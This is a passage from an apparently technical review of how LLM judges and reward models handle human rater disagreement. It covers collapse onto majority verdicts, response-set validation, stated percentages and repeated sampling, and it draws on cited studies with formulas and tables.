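Zhang and colleagues report that the reward models favored one response about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner, even when trained on every vote. This result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because keeping the votes should have fixed the problem if aggregation were its only cause.

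However, the loss argument identifies the best prediction only for a model that can recognize contested pairs. A small model trained on about 10,000 pairs may learn how often people disagree without learning which pairs they disagree on. Training on every MultiPref vote lowered the average probability on agreed pairs to 0.67, when it should have been close to 1. A similar probability would be nearly right for a 60-to-40 pair. The model trained on all votes therefore had a different fault from verdict collapse. Its predictions were uncertain in general, and it could not distinguish agreed pairs from contested ones.

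The measure also makes the models look more decisive than they are. Since it uses the response the model prefers, it cannot fall below 0.5, and any random error in the rewards raises it. On a pair that everyone considers a tie, an accidental reward gap of 0.4 in either direction gives a probability of 0.6.

Another kind of reward model, which predicted each response's helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, also favored one response less strongly on divided pairs than on agreed pairs, so "about as strongly" is somewhat too strong for it too. With majority labels, the average gap between the two responses' predicted scores was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 0.86 on agreed ties and 1.22 on divided pairs, halfway between the other two. But the gap was 1.34 on pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and a reward model that detected disagreement should have had a smaller gap on those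 pairs.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had already proposed a reason for such failures. Preference learning assumes that a reward model receives all the information people use when they choose, and the paper calls whatever is missing "hidden context". For example, an annotator's expertise may determine whether a technical answer seems helpful, but the reward model receives only the text. The paper's method estimates a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution helps developers detect hidden context and account for the risk of a bad outcome.

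Suppose 60 of 100 people give response A a score of 5 and the other 40 give it a 1, while everyone gives response B a 3. A has the higher mean, 3.4, and an ordinary reward model would rank it higher. A developer who wants to avoid responses that many people dislike could choose B, but would need a model that keeps the distribution of scores to see that 40 people gave A a 1.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues similarly trained reward models on every vote and had them predict distributions. This raised the models' AUROC for telling divided pairs from agreed ones by 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping the votes may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, because the model also needs an output that can express disagreement.

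The paper also found that LLM judges consistently picked a winner where people disagreed. This penalized chatbots that refused an unsafe request or asked for clarification of a vague one, although some people preferred those responses. It proposed identifying such comparisons and removing them from benchmarks. That makes chatbot rankings fairer, but the judge still picks a winner where people disagree, and the benchmark no longer includes the comparisons that would reveal this.

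### How agreement scores select judges

Testing can favor collapse even when training does not. Suppose an evaluator compares several judges, or several prompts for one judge, and keeps the one that agrees most often with people. On the running item, a judge that answers A with probability $q$ has an expected agreement of

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

with a randomly chosen rater, and of $q$ with the majority label. Both scores are highest for the judge that never says B, which is why the always-A judge beats one that answers in the human proportions, by 60 to 52 percent against individual raters and by 100 to 60 percent against the majority label.

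The majority label makes the incentive to favor A five times as strong, since each percentage point of probability moved from B to A adds a full point to the score instead of a fifth of a point. If a quarter of the items in a test were like this one and the judges performed equally well on the rest, the collapsed judge would lead by 10 points overall, which would give an evaluator a strong reason to choose it.

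In training, keeping every vote is enough to move the optimum to 0.6. In testing it isn't, because an agreement score counts only whether two answers match. The evaluator also has to ask the judge for a probability and use a score that rewards accurate probabilities. One such score is the squared error against each vote, with A counted as 1 and B as 0:

$$0.6(1-q)^2 + 0.4q^2.$$

This is 0.40 for the always-A judge and 0.24 for a judge that reports 0.6, which is the lowest possible value.

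Guerdan and colleagues list many studies that validate judges against majority labels, which they call the status quo. They found that evaluators seldom compare a judge with the full distribution of votes. The pressure to select judges that match the majority is therefore common in practice, but no experiment in these sources measures how much more concentrated it makes judges' answers.

### When raters would accept both answers

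When people are forced to choose one option, even the full distribution of votes can mislead an evaluator. Guerdan and colleagues instead propose asking each person for a response set, which contains every option that person finds reasonable. With two options, A and B, the set can be A alone, B alone, or both.

Their model explains a forced-choice vote in three steps. Let $\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ be the shares of people who hold each response set, $\mathbf{E}$ a matrix of the probabilities that a person reports a different set by mistake, and $\mathbf{F}$ a matrix of the probabilities that someone with a given set picks each option when allowed only one. The distribution of forced choices is then

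$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^*.$$

If nobody makes mistakes and people who accept both answers choose A with probability $f$, the share of votes for A is

$$O_A = \theta_{\{A\}} + f\,\theta_{\{A,B\}}.$$

Very different populations can produce the same vote. In the table, people who accept both answers choose between them evenly.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
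| Accept only A | 60% | 20% |
| Accept only B | 40% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 80% |
| Forced-choice vote, A to B | 60 to 40 | 60 to 40 |
| Find B reasonable | 40% | 80% |

If B means "toxic" and a platform suppresses texts that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should allow the text in the first population and suppress it in the second. The platform can't tell from the votes which population it has. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when raters make no mistakes, their response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if every set contains a single option. Clearer rating instructions could bring a task closer to that condition.

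If people who accept both answers tend to pick "not toxic" while a judge that also accepts both tends to pick "toxic", the two will often disagree even though they consider the same answers reasonable. An evaluator who measured agreement with the majority label might then reject a suitable judge. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found this measure unreliable under these conditions.

They also showed how the choice of measure affects real judges, using five commercial models as judges and Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings. The human raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers varied an assumption, $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty in preference tuning), about how many of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then used each measure to select a judge and calculated how often that judge's allow-or-suppress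 decisions matched those based on people's response sets, with a cutoff of 0.5.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Selected by majority agreement | Selected by squared error on response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Majority agreement selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time. That was the best choice up to $\beta = 0.2$, but at $\beta = 0.3$ Mistral Small led to the right decision far more often. KL divergence, another common measure, selected one model or the other depending on which distribution came first in the formula, so Guerdan and colleagues recommend the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence for comparing distributions.

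The table supports response sets less strongly than the paper suggests. When $\beta$ was small, squared error on response sets selected a judge that almost always led to the wrong decision. Mistral Small's results rise from 0.06 to 1.00 as $\beta$ increases, which would also happen if it called nearly every comment toxic. At $\beta = 0.4$, a comment passes the 0.5 cutoff once a sixth of people have called it toxic, so most comments might count as toxic, and a judge that called nearly all of them toxic would score very well. The researchers had no measurement of $\beta$ among people. They considered values of at least 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, but the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11.

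The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), reports a broader test of nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed as much as 31 percent worse than those selected with response sets. This result is good evidence that forced-choice validation can select the wrong judge, but only indirect evidence about collapse, since a judge that does well on response sets may still give the same single verdict every time.

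### Mistakes and real disagreement

A good reason to use majority voting is that it removes mistakes. If a question has a correct answer and each rater independently finds it 70 percent of the time, the majority of three raters is right 78 percent of the time, and the majority of five is right 84 percent of the time. The model should then learn to give the correct answer with certainty, and training on every vote would teach it to imitate the raters' errors. If A is the correct answer, the always-A judge is a good judge on that question.

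Mistakes account for some disagreement in preference data. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 divided pairs from each of two datasets and assigned one or more causes to each pair. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to disagreement in 14 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Differences in length contributed in 38 and 44 percent, differences in format in 20 and 32 percent, and unclear requests in 20 and 22 percent. For example, one request asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators could reasonably prefer either the 356-word response or the 53-word one. The samples are small and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, but majority voting on these pairs would have removed differences of taste more often than errors.

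Nie and colleagues checked each worker on items with a known answer, because cleaning the data by voting would have erased the disagreement they wanted to measure. An answer counted as known if more than 95 percent of 50 earlier raters had agreed on it. Workers had to label five of these items correctly to begin and then complete a training round. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check. The researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75 percent or who made four mistakes in a row. The remaining workers' average accuracy on known items settled at around 92 percent.

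That accuracy gives a rough idea of how much disagreement carelessness could explain. If people choose the opposite of their real view 8 percent of the time and a share $s$ of them really prefers A, the share who vote for A is $0.92s + 0.08(1-s)$. For this to be 0.6, $s$ must be about 0.62. Mistakes at this rate could turn unanimity into a 92-to-8 vote but would hardly change a 60-to-40 split. The calculation optimistically assumes that mistakes are no more common on hard items than on easy ones.

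Repeating the survey with new raters would not settle the question, since careless raters would reproduce the same 60-to-40 split as long as they made the same mistakes at the same rate. It helps more to ask the same people again, to let them choose more than one answer, and to ask for their reasons. Here is what one would expect for three possible causes of the split:

| Cause of the 60-to-40 vote | Same person asked again | Allowed to mark both | Reasons given for B |
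|---|---|---|---|
| A is correct, and people make random mistakes | Same answer 52% of the time | Few mark both | Weak or missing |
| Everyone accepts both, and picks A 60% of the time | Same answer 52% of the time | Nearly everyone marks both | Sound, often from people who also defend A |
| People hold different, stable views | Same answer nearly every time | Few mark both | Sound, from people who reject A |

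Only the first cause justifies replacing the votes with a majority label. People can also share a stable misconception. Only their reasons would distinguish this case from the third row, so someone has to judge whether those reasons are sound.

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) classified the sources of disagreement in a sample of 450 ChaosNLI items and treated an item as having one true label if at least 80 of its 100 raters agreed. That cutoff can't show whether the raters who disagreed were mistaken. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) collected people's explanations for their labels. In one example, the premise is that the original wax models of the river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. Some people chose "neutral" because the text doesn't mention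 visitor numbers, while others chose "entailment" because museums usually attract many people.

Both readings are reasonable. The original MNLI labels for this item were unanimously "neutral", but the new labels were 73 percent "neutral", 23 percent "entailment" and 4 percent "contradiction". If the new shares are accurate, five raters would all choose "neutral" about 21 percent of the time, so a contested item can get a unanimous vote when few people label it.

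## Prompts that ask for one answer

Evaluators usually ask an LLM judge which of two answers is better and allow only the replies A and B. For the running item, "A" is correct if "better" means what most raters prefer. The judge may also be able to predict that roughly 40 of 100 people would choose B, but the prompt doesn't ask for that estimate. If this explanation is right, evaluators can recover the split by asking a different question, without changing the model.

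### One item, several questions

Near-certainty about the winner is compatible with an accurate estimate of the split. Suppose a judge's estimate of A's share, $s$, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the prompt asks which answer most people prefer, the probability of A should be the probability that $s$ is above one half:

$$P(s > 0.5) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.05}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.98,$$

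where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If the prompt asks for the share instead, the same judge should reply "60 percent". So a token probability of 0.98 for A can be a correct answer to the question of who would win a vote. It doesn't prove by itself that tuning or majority labels damaged the model.

Asking for the judge's confidence would not recover the minority view either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the majority label with 100 percent confidence on an item that annotators split 60 to 40. The model's calibration error is zero, but its answer shows none of the disagreement.

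Suppose that 50 of the 100 raters are experts, of whom 15 prefer A, and that 45 of the other 50 raters prefer A. The correct reply then depends on the prompt:

| Prompt | Correct reply | Pluralist aim |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would most raters prefer? | A | None |
| What share of raters would prefer A? | 60 percent | Distributional |
| Which answer would experts prefer? | B | Steerable |
| What is the best case for each answer? | One case for A and one for B | Overton |

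A developer choosing which answer to show users needs only the verdict "A", but that verdict doesn't show how many users would have preferred the other answer. Similarly, the answer to the question about experts leaves out the 15 who prefer A. Combining one verdict from each group would give an even split. To recover the 60 percent, an evaluator needs the share within each group: $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.6$.

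### Ties and fixed rubrics

A "tie" or "cannot say" option lets the judge avoid picking a winner, but the evaluator can't tell whether the judge rated the answers equally good, predicted that people would disagree about them, or had too little information.

A clearer prompt would offer these meanings as separate options and define how large a minority counts as division, for example at least one third. The correct reply would then be "people divide" for the running item and "A" for a 90-to-10 item. But the reply would be the same for 60-to-40 and 50-to-50 items, so an evaluator who needs the share still has to ask for it.

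A prompt that lets the judge mark every reasonable answer is useful for the Overton aim, but a reply that marks both A and B doesn't show how many people prefer each.

One verdict is appropriate when a fixed rubric settles the item. If the shorter of two correct answers wins under the rubric, and A is shorter, the verdict should be A even if 40 people like B more, because they are judging something other than length. But if the rubric rewards the more "respectful" answer, people may just disagree about what "respectful" means instead.

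### Stated shares in opinion surveys

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) is an early test of how much the form of the question matters. The researchers asked models to predict how groups such as Democrats or women would answer multiple-choice questions from U.S. and international opinion surveys, and from a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. They obtained the predictions in three ways: from the probabilities of the answer tokens, from a string of 30 simulated answers, and from percentages the model stated directly.

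| Source of the distribution | Average total variation distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, 30 simulated answers | 0.278 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Equal shares for every option, no model | 0.363 |

GPT-4's token probabilities were further from the distribution of people's answers than an equal split across the options was, but the percentages it stated were closer than that split. Part of the distance for simulated answers is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the human distribution itself would be 0.115 away from it on average.

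Meister and colleagues also told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities didn't match the number in the prompt, although their stated percentages and simulated sequences came much closer. So a model can be given the right distribution and still produce misleading token probabilities. This supports the prompt explanation but doesn't rule out preference tuning as a cause. Tuning may have concentrated the model's single answers on one outcome, and asking for percentages may avoid that effect.

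### Annotators who disagree

Ni and colleagues tested stated shares on tasks closer to a judge's usual work. Their five datasets covered hate speech in social media posts (Gab Hate Corpus); positive, negative and ambiguous emotions in posts (GoEmotions); and preferences between chatbot responses (HelpSteer2). Every item had at least four annotators. From each dataset, they used 1,000 random items and 200 divided items on which the minority's share was between one third and one half.

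All the prompts included the annotation guidelines and told the model to consider why people might disagree. One version asked for the share of annotators who would choose a label. The other asked for the label that most annotators would choose, and the researchers counted the answers over ten runs. On divided items, the stated shares were closer than the counted answers to the annotators' shares in 98.3 percent of 120 comparisons, which covered different models, datasets and prompts. Counting answers usually predicted the majority label better, with stated shares ahead in only 28.3 percent of comparisons.

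However, the two versions asked different questions. A model that correctly estimated a 60-to-40 split should name the majority label ten times out of ten, which would put it 0.4 away from the annotators. Without written reasoning or solved examples, the three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters had average distances of 0.43 to 0.50 on the divided items. Judges that gave the same answer every time on a given item, and sometimes picked the minority's, would have about the same distances. The experiment is therefore good evidence that asking for the majority label loses information about how divided the annotators were, but it doesn't show that repeated sampling would fail with another prompt.

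Ni and colleagues also compared each reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, with an ordinary chat model built on the same pretrained base. Developers train the chat models with human feedback, and the reasoning models on tasks like mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The table shows the average distance between stated and actual shares on the divided items when the prompt had no solved examples.

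| Task | Chat models, no written reasoning | Chat models, with written reasoning | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Written reasoning brought the chat models closer to the annotators on every task. The reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned in writing, and rarely improved significantly when forced to think longer. But they did better than chat models without written reasoning on four of the five tasks, so the results don't show that training on checkable answers generally destroys information about disagreement. Four of the five reasoning models are smaller models trained on R1's output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

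On average, the stated shares are less accurate than a fixed answer of "50 percent" would be. The minority's share on every divided item is at least one third, so the fixed answer would never be off by more than 0.167, and every average error in the table is larger than that. This baseline has an unfair advantage, though, because the researchers had already picked out the divided items, and an evaluator normally doesn't know which ones they are.

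Ni and colleagues tested whether models could identify those items by correlating the variance implied by the stated shares with the variance of the human labels on the random items. A yes-or-no label with share $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 for the running item and 0.09 for a 90-to-10 item. Without solved examples, the average correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They were only 0.14 to 0.18 on chatbot responses, the task most like a judge's.

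A model can do well on one of the two measures and fail on the other. ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers trained on annotators' shares, was 0.094 from the annotators on divided chatbot comparisons, about half the distance of the best prompted model. But its correlation on random comparisons was 0.003, so it could barely tell divided pairs from agreed ones.

Other changes to the setup gave mixed results. Adding five solved examples to the prompt increased the distance in every comparison on random chatbot responses, but reduced it in 80 percent of comparisons on random hate speech posts. Larger models had a clearer advantage in predicting the majority label than in predicting the shares on divided items.

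### When written reasoning helps

Written reasoning improved the chat models' estimates, although earlier experiments found that it narrows a judge's verdicts. Both findings can hold because the prompts ask for different kinds of answer. A judge asked for a winner has to end its explanation with A or B, while a judge asked for a share can consider both sides and end with "60 percent". Even if the judge then puts 99 percent of its probability on that number, the number still shows the division.

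In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer survey questions as a person from a given country and used the probabilities of the answer tokens as the predicted distribution. Having the model first write an analysis of the diverse views in that country made the predictions worse in seven of eight comparisons. For Mistral-7B, the Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey results rose from 0.322 to 0.391 on the full set of questions. Ni and colleagues used different models and tasks, so the comparison isn't exact, but the results fit the idea that reasoning about many views doesn't help much if the last step allows only one answer.

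Ni and colleagues suggest a reason why reasoning models did worse than chat models that also reasoned. They read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85 percent of them, R1's reasoning relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way, while V3's reasoning took into account people with different backgrounds. For example, R1's reasoning about a post that mocked "the left" didn't treat the left as a protected group, but V3's included the point that people on the left might find the post offensive.

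R1's assumption would be right if the rubric settled every item, but applying the hate speech guidelines means judging whether a post demeans or degrades people, and careful readers can disagree about that. V3 also predicted more division than R1 in 87.5 percent of the cases. A general tendency to predict division brings a model closer to the annotators on divided items, even if it can't distinguish those items from the rest. Ni and colleagues note that R1 did better on random items, many of which had little disagreement, so V3's advantage doesn't necessarily reflect greater knowledge of the annotators.

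### Asking for several views within a country

Wu and colleagues define majority-default collapse as a model concentrating probability on one option even though many people chose others. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results with 28,763 question-country pairs. They counted a pair as having no clear majority if no option had more than 60 percent of the answers, which was true of 56.8 percent of pairs. The running example would narrowly qualify. The share falls to 46.3 percent with a cutoff of 55 percent and rises to 66.0 percent with a cutoff of 65 percent.

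Their method replaces the question about a whole country with many questions about people in it. First, a language model chooses which attributes matter for the question, such as education or religion, in addition to age and gender. The method combines these attributes into groups and removes implausible ones. The model then writes a short biography of a typical member of each group and up to three different views such a person might hold. Finally, a model answers the survey question from each view, and the method averages the answer probabilities within each group, then across groups. The method uses population statistics but no survey answers.

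The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance for Mistral-7B. Modular Pluralism is an earlier method that averages the predictions of models trained on texts from different communities.

| Method | Divided questions (top answer at most 60%) | Settled questions (top answer above 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the country | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Modular Pluralism | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.26 | 0.32 |

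Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from reducing collapse on divided questions. The comparison with Modular Pluralism supports this, since the improvement is 0.06 on divided questions and 0.02 on settled ones. But the improvements over asking the question directly are 0.04 and 0.03, so the method helps almost as much on settled questions.

All three methods also made larger errors on settled questions than on contested ones, the opposite of what collapse onto the majority's answer would produce. A judge that always gives the majority's answer has a total variation distance from people's answers of 0.4 on a 60-to-40 question, but only 0.1 on a 90-to-10 question. This pattern suggests that the models often favored the wrong option or spread their probability too widely. The results therefore show that the method improves predictions, but not that collapse onto the majority's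 answer was the main problem.

Most of the improvement also doesn't require demographic groups. When Wu and colleagues removed the groups but still asked for several views from the country, the four models they tested kept 59 to 71 percent of the error reduction on GlobalOpinionQA. When they kept the groups but asked for only one view from each, the two Qwen models did hardly better than with a direct question.

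One of the paper's examples, on whether Pakistan should put the environment ahead of economic growth, shows how asking for several views can produce a spread. From a single biography of a 25-year-old salesman in Karachi, the model wrote one view that favors the environment and another that favors a balance. The first led to a probability of 0.88 for the two "agree" options, and the second to 0.28. The method gives both views equal weight because it has no data on how common they are. On the running item, a model that wrote one argument for A and one for B might likewise end up near an even split, whether the real vote was 60 to 40 or 90 to 10.

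### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling applies the same idea to open-ended requests. For example, the prompt asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues recommend a version in which the model samples either from the full range of responses or only from unusual ones, each with a probability below 0.10.

They argue that a tuned model still gives its most typical reply to each prompt, but which reply is typical depends on what the prompt asks for. A request for one joke produces the most conventional joke, and a request for a list produces several jokes without showing how common each is. A request for jokes with their probabilities should produce something close to the distribution the model learned in pretraining, before typicality bias and tuning narrowed it.

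In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet was asked to name U.S. states and give a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a collection of pretraining text (KL divergence 0.12). When asked directly for a state, it mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

How often an answer appears in text is the wrong target for a judge. If 80 percent of the texts about the running item defend A, a prompt that perfectly recovered the pretraining distribution would return 80 percent, not the raters' 60 percent. An evaluator who wants the raters' share should ask for it and say who the raters are. Verbalized Sampling suits the Overton aim better, because it can bring up reasons for B that the judge would otherwise leave out.

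The probabilities may add little even for that purpose. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with a plain request for all the answers to a set of simple questions. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possible answers with the plain request and 87.2 percent when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4 percent with the plain request and 93.8 percent with probabilities. Most of the coverage seems to come from asking for many answers, though this comparison doesn't test whether the stated probabilities are accurate.

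### Knowledge, guesses and stereotypes

When a judge answers "60 percent", the number may reflect information about the raters, or the judge may give a similar number for every difficult item. Repeating the question can't distinguish these cases, because the judge can give the same number each time in both.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found that individual models gave stable answers but differed greatly from one another. They asked nine models to state how likely a traveler was to choose each of 300 U.S. airports, and ran similar tests with restaurants and products. A single model's top choices quickly stabilized over repeated runs. But for 20 descriptions of travelers, Llama models of different sizes agreed on the most likely destination only 5 to 30 percent of the time.

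The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sizes of Llama ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the traveler's age shifted a model's answers by 0.33 on average, and changing the education level shifted them by 0.26. The choice of model therefore usually mattered more than the wording of the prompt, although the two largest Llama models didn't clearly differ by more than the largest effects of wording.

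Huang and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, but disagreement between models still limits how accurate they can all be. Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the divergence, obeys the triangle inequality. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are two models' distributions and $p$ is the human one, then

$$d(q_1,p) + d(q_2,p) \ge d(q_1,q_2).$$

Two distributions with a divergence of 0.36 are 0.6 apart, so whatever the human distribution is, at least one of them must be 0.3 or more away from it. Models may agree more closely on a choice between two answers than on a choice among 300 airports, but an evaluator should check whether they do before trusting one model's estimate.

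The survey results give better evidence of knowledge, because Meister and colleagues compared models' estimates with real answers and with people's guesses. Crowd workers' estimates of how each group would answer had an average total variation distance of 0.250 from the actual answers. GPT-4's stated percentages were slightly closer, at 0.204, on the same two sets of questions. So GPT-4 had some information about people's opinions, but Meister and colleagues point out that people are poor at guessing what others think, and such guesses are no substitute for a survey.

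Some of the errors look like stereotypes. When the prompt told models to answer as Democrats, the models predicted that 13 percent would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25 percent "very likely". The actual figures were 33 percent "very unlikely" and 12 percent "very likely". The errors became much smaller when the prompt included real answer distributions for five similar questions, but this requires existing human data.

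Stereotypes about different groups can also cancel out when the groups are pooled. Wu and colleagues checked for this by comparing their predictions with individual survey responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.211 for whole countries and 0.267 for demographic groups within them. An evaluator who plans to ask a judge what experts think therefore needs experts' votes to check the answer.

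## What repeated sampling and panels can recover

If greedy decoding is the only reason a judge always gives the majority answer, an evaluator can recover the split in human opinion by running the judge many times with random sampling. If the judge's probabilities are concentrated on one answer, more runs will mostly repeat it. The evaluator could then use a panel of different models, which helps only if the models don't all favor the same answer.

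### Fifty runs of one judge

Each run draws one verdict from the judge distribution $q$. Over many runs, the share of B verdicts approaches $q_B$, the judge's probability of B, regardless of what share of people prefer B. The chance that $n$ independent runs contain no B verdict is $(1-q_B)^n$.

| Judge's probability of A | Average number of B verdicts in 50 runs | Chance of no B verdict in 50 runs |
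|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 98.3% | 0.85 | 42% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

If the judge gives A a probability of 60 percent, matching the raters' split, 50 runs estimate that split with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, preference tuning turned the same split into a 98.3 percent probability of A. In 42 percent of 50-run batches from that judge, the evaluator would see only A verdicts. In most of the others, B's share would be 2 or 4 percent. Ten thousand runs would measure the judge's 1.7 percent probability of B precisely, but the total variation distance between the judge and the raters would still be 0.383.

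In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) calls averaging over repeated runs the standard remedy for an inconsistent judge, but objects that it treats all variation as noise. Taking the majority verdict has the same problem. If a judge picks A with 60 percent probability, the majority verdict is A 75 percent of the time with 11 runs and 98 percent of the time with 99 runs. More runs therefore bring the result closer to that of greedy decoding. An evaluator who wants to preserve the split has to report how many runs gave each verdict.

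If a judge answers with a single token, the token probabilities already contain everything that repeated runs would show. Sampling adds information when the judge writes an explanation before its verdict. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of the possible explanations favored A, fifty runs with a new explanation sampled each time would give about 30 verdicts for A and 20 for B.

### Why a judge changes its verdict

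The flip rate in Yagubyan's experiment averaged 13.6 percent over 50 runs per question. For each of the two judges, it was above 20 percent on 28 percent of the questions. To see how many runs an evaluator needs, Yagubyan drew smaller batches from the 50 runs and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent took 11 runs on average. On the 15 questions with the most flips, even 50 runs were too few to reach 95 percent.

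These numbers measure how quickly a judge's own most frequent verdict emerges, so a collapsed judge looks best. A judge that answers A with a probability of 98.3 percent passes the 95 percent mark in one run, while a judge that matched the raters on the running item would need about 65. Yagubyan counts departures from the usual verdict as incorrect outcomes, about 14 in a benchmark of 100 questions. That is reasonable when a question has a right answer, but on the running item it would count every B verdict as an error.

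Yagubyan had no human votes to compare the flips with. If the flips reflected human disagreement, the two judges should flip on the same kinds of question. On coding questions, the flip rates were 39 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 22 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. On ethics questions, they were 0 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 27 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. These differences are only weak evidence against the flips reflecting human disagreement, because there were just two ethics questions and three coding questions.

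The order of the answers could also produce flips. Suppose a judge picks A 98 percent of the time when A comes first and 22 percent of the time when A comes second. If the software shuffles the order, A wins 60 percent of the runs, which matches the raters exactly but only by accident. Tallying the two orders separately would reveal the effect of the order.

At temperature 0, Yagubyan's average flip rates fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent, but GPT-4.1-mini still flipped half the time on one question. That result looks like an order effect, because a judge that always picks the first answer would flip about half the time if the order was still shuffled. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical variation in OpenAI's service.

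Yagubyan also rewrote the prompt without changing its meaning and tested both versions on 10 questions. The most frequent verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, and the flip rate changed by 13.4 percentage points on average, about as much as the average flip rate. Flip rates this sensitive to wording are a poor measure of how people divide on two answers, because that division doesn't depend on how an evaluator words the judge's instructions. The answers were also closely matched, with average scores above 9 out of 10. A judge may flip between two good answers because it rates them equally, even if people would not be split over them.

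Ni and colleagues compared model answers with human labels. In 95 percent of 120 comparisons on randomly chosen items, the shares a model stated tracked the variance among annotators better than the variance in ten sampled answers did. But the sampled answers came from a prompt that asked for the majority label, so we would expect them to vary little.

Even when a judge's distribution is spread across several answers, the spread may reflect a lack of information instead of disagreement among people. Lail asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to predict the results of 100 rolls of a weighted three-sided die from a description of the die. When the description contained no useful information, the model predicted equal shares for all three sides. An even split between A and B could likewise be a prediction that people will divide evenly, or it could result from having no information about their views.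 Repeated runs would look the same in both cases.

A judge that never changes its verdict can still be wrong. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report by the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) had a Gemini model predict which version of a web page had won a real test with customers. The model voted many times on each test, with the pages in both orders. On all 31 tests where its votes were unanimous and an earlier run was available for comparison, the earlier run had produced the same verdict. But the 33 unanimous verdicts in the new run were right only 75.8 percent of the time, while always choosing the new version of the page would have been right 93.9 percent of the time. The repeated verdicts showed only that the model had a stable lean. The sample is small, and customers' behavior is a different target from raters' opinions.

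### Why more samples add little

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the lack of variety in generated text to two faults in a model's probabilities. In the paper's terms, a model is order-calibrated if it gives every token that can lead to a valid answer a higher probability than every token that can't. It is shape-calibrated if it gives each token a probability in proportion to the number of valid answers that begin with it. Neither term refers to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across 14 models, both properties often failed.

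The paper measures diversity as the effective number of valid answers, $e^{H}$, divided by the total number of valid answers, where $H$ is the entropy, in natural logarithms, of the model's distribution over valid answers. For the running item, a judge distribution of $(0.6, 0.4)$ has 1.96 effective answers, and $(0.983, 0.017)$ has 1.09. A judge with the second distribution needs 59 runs on average to produce its first B. In the paper's example from text generation, GPT-5.5 almost always answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked repeatedly to name a random city in the world.

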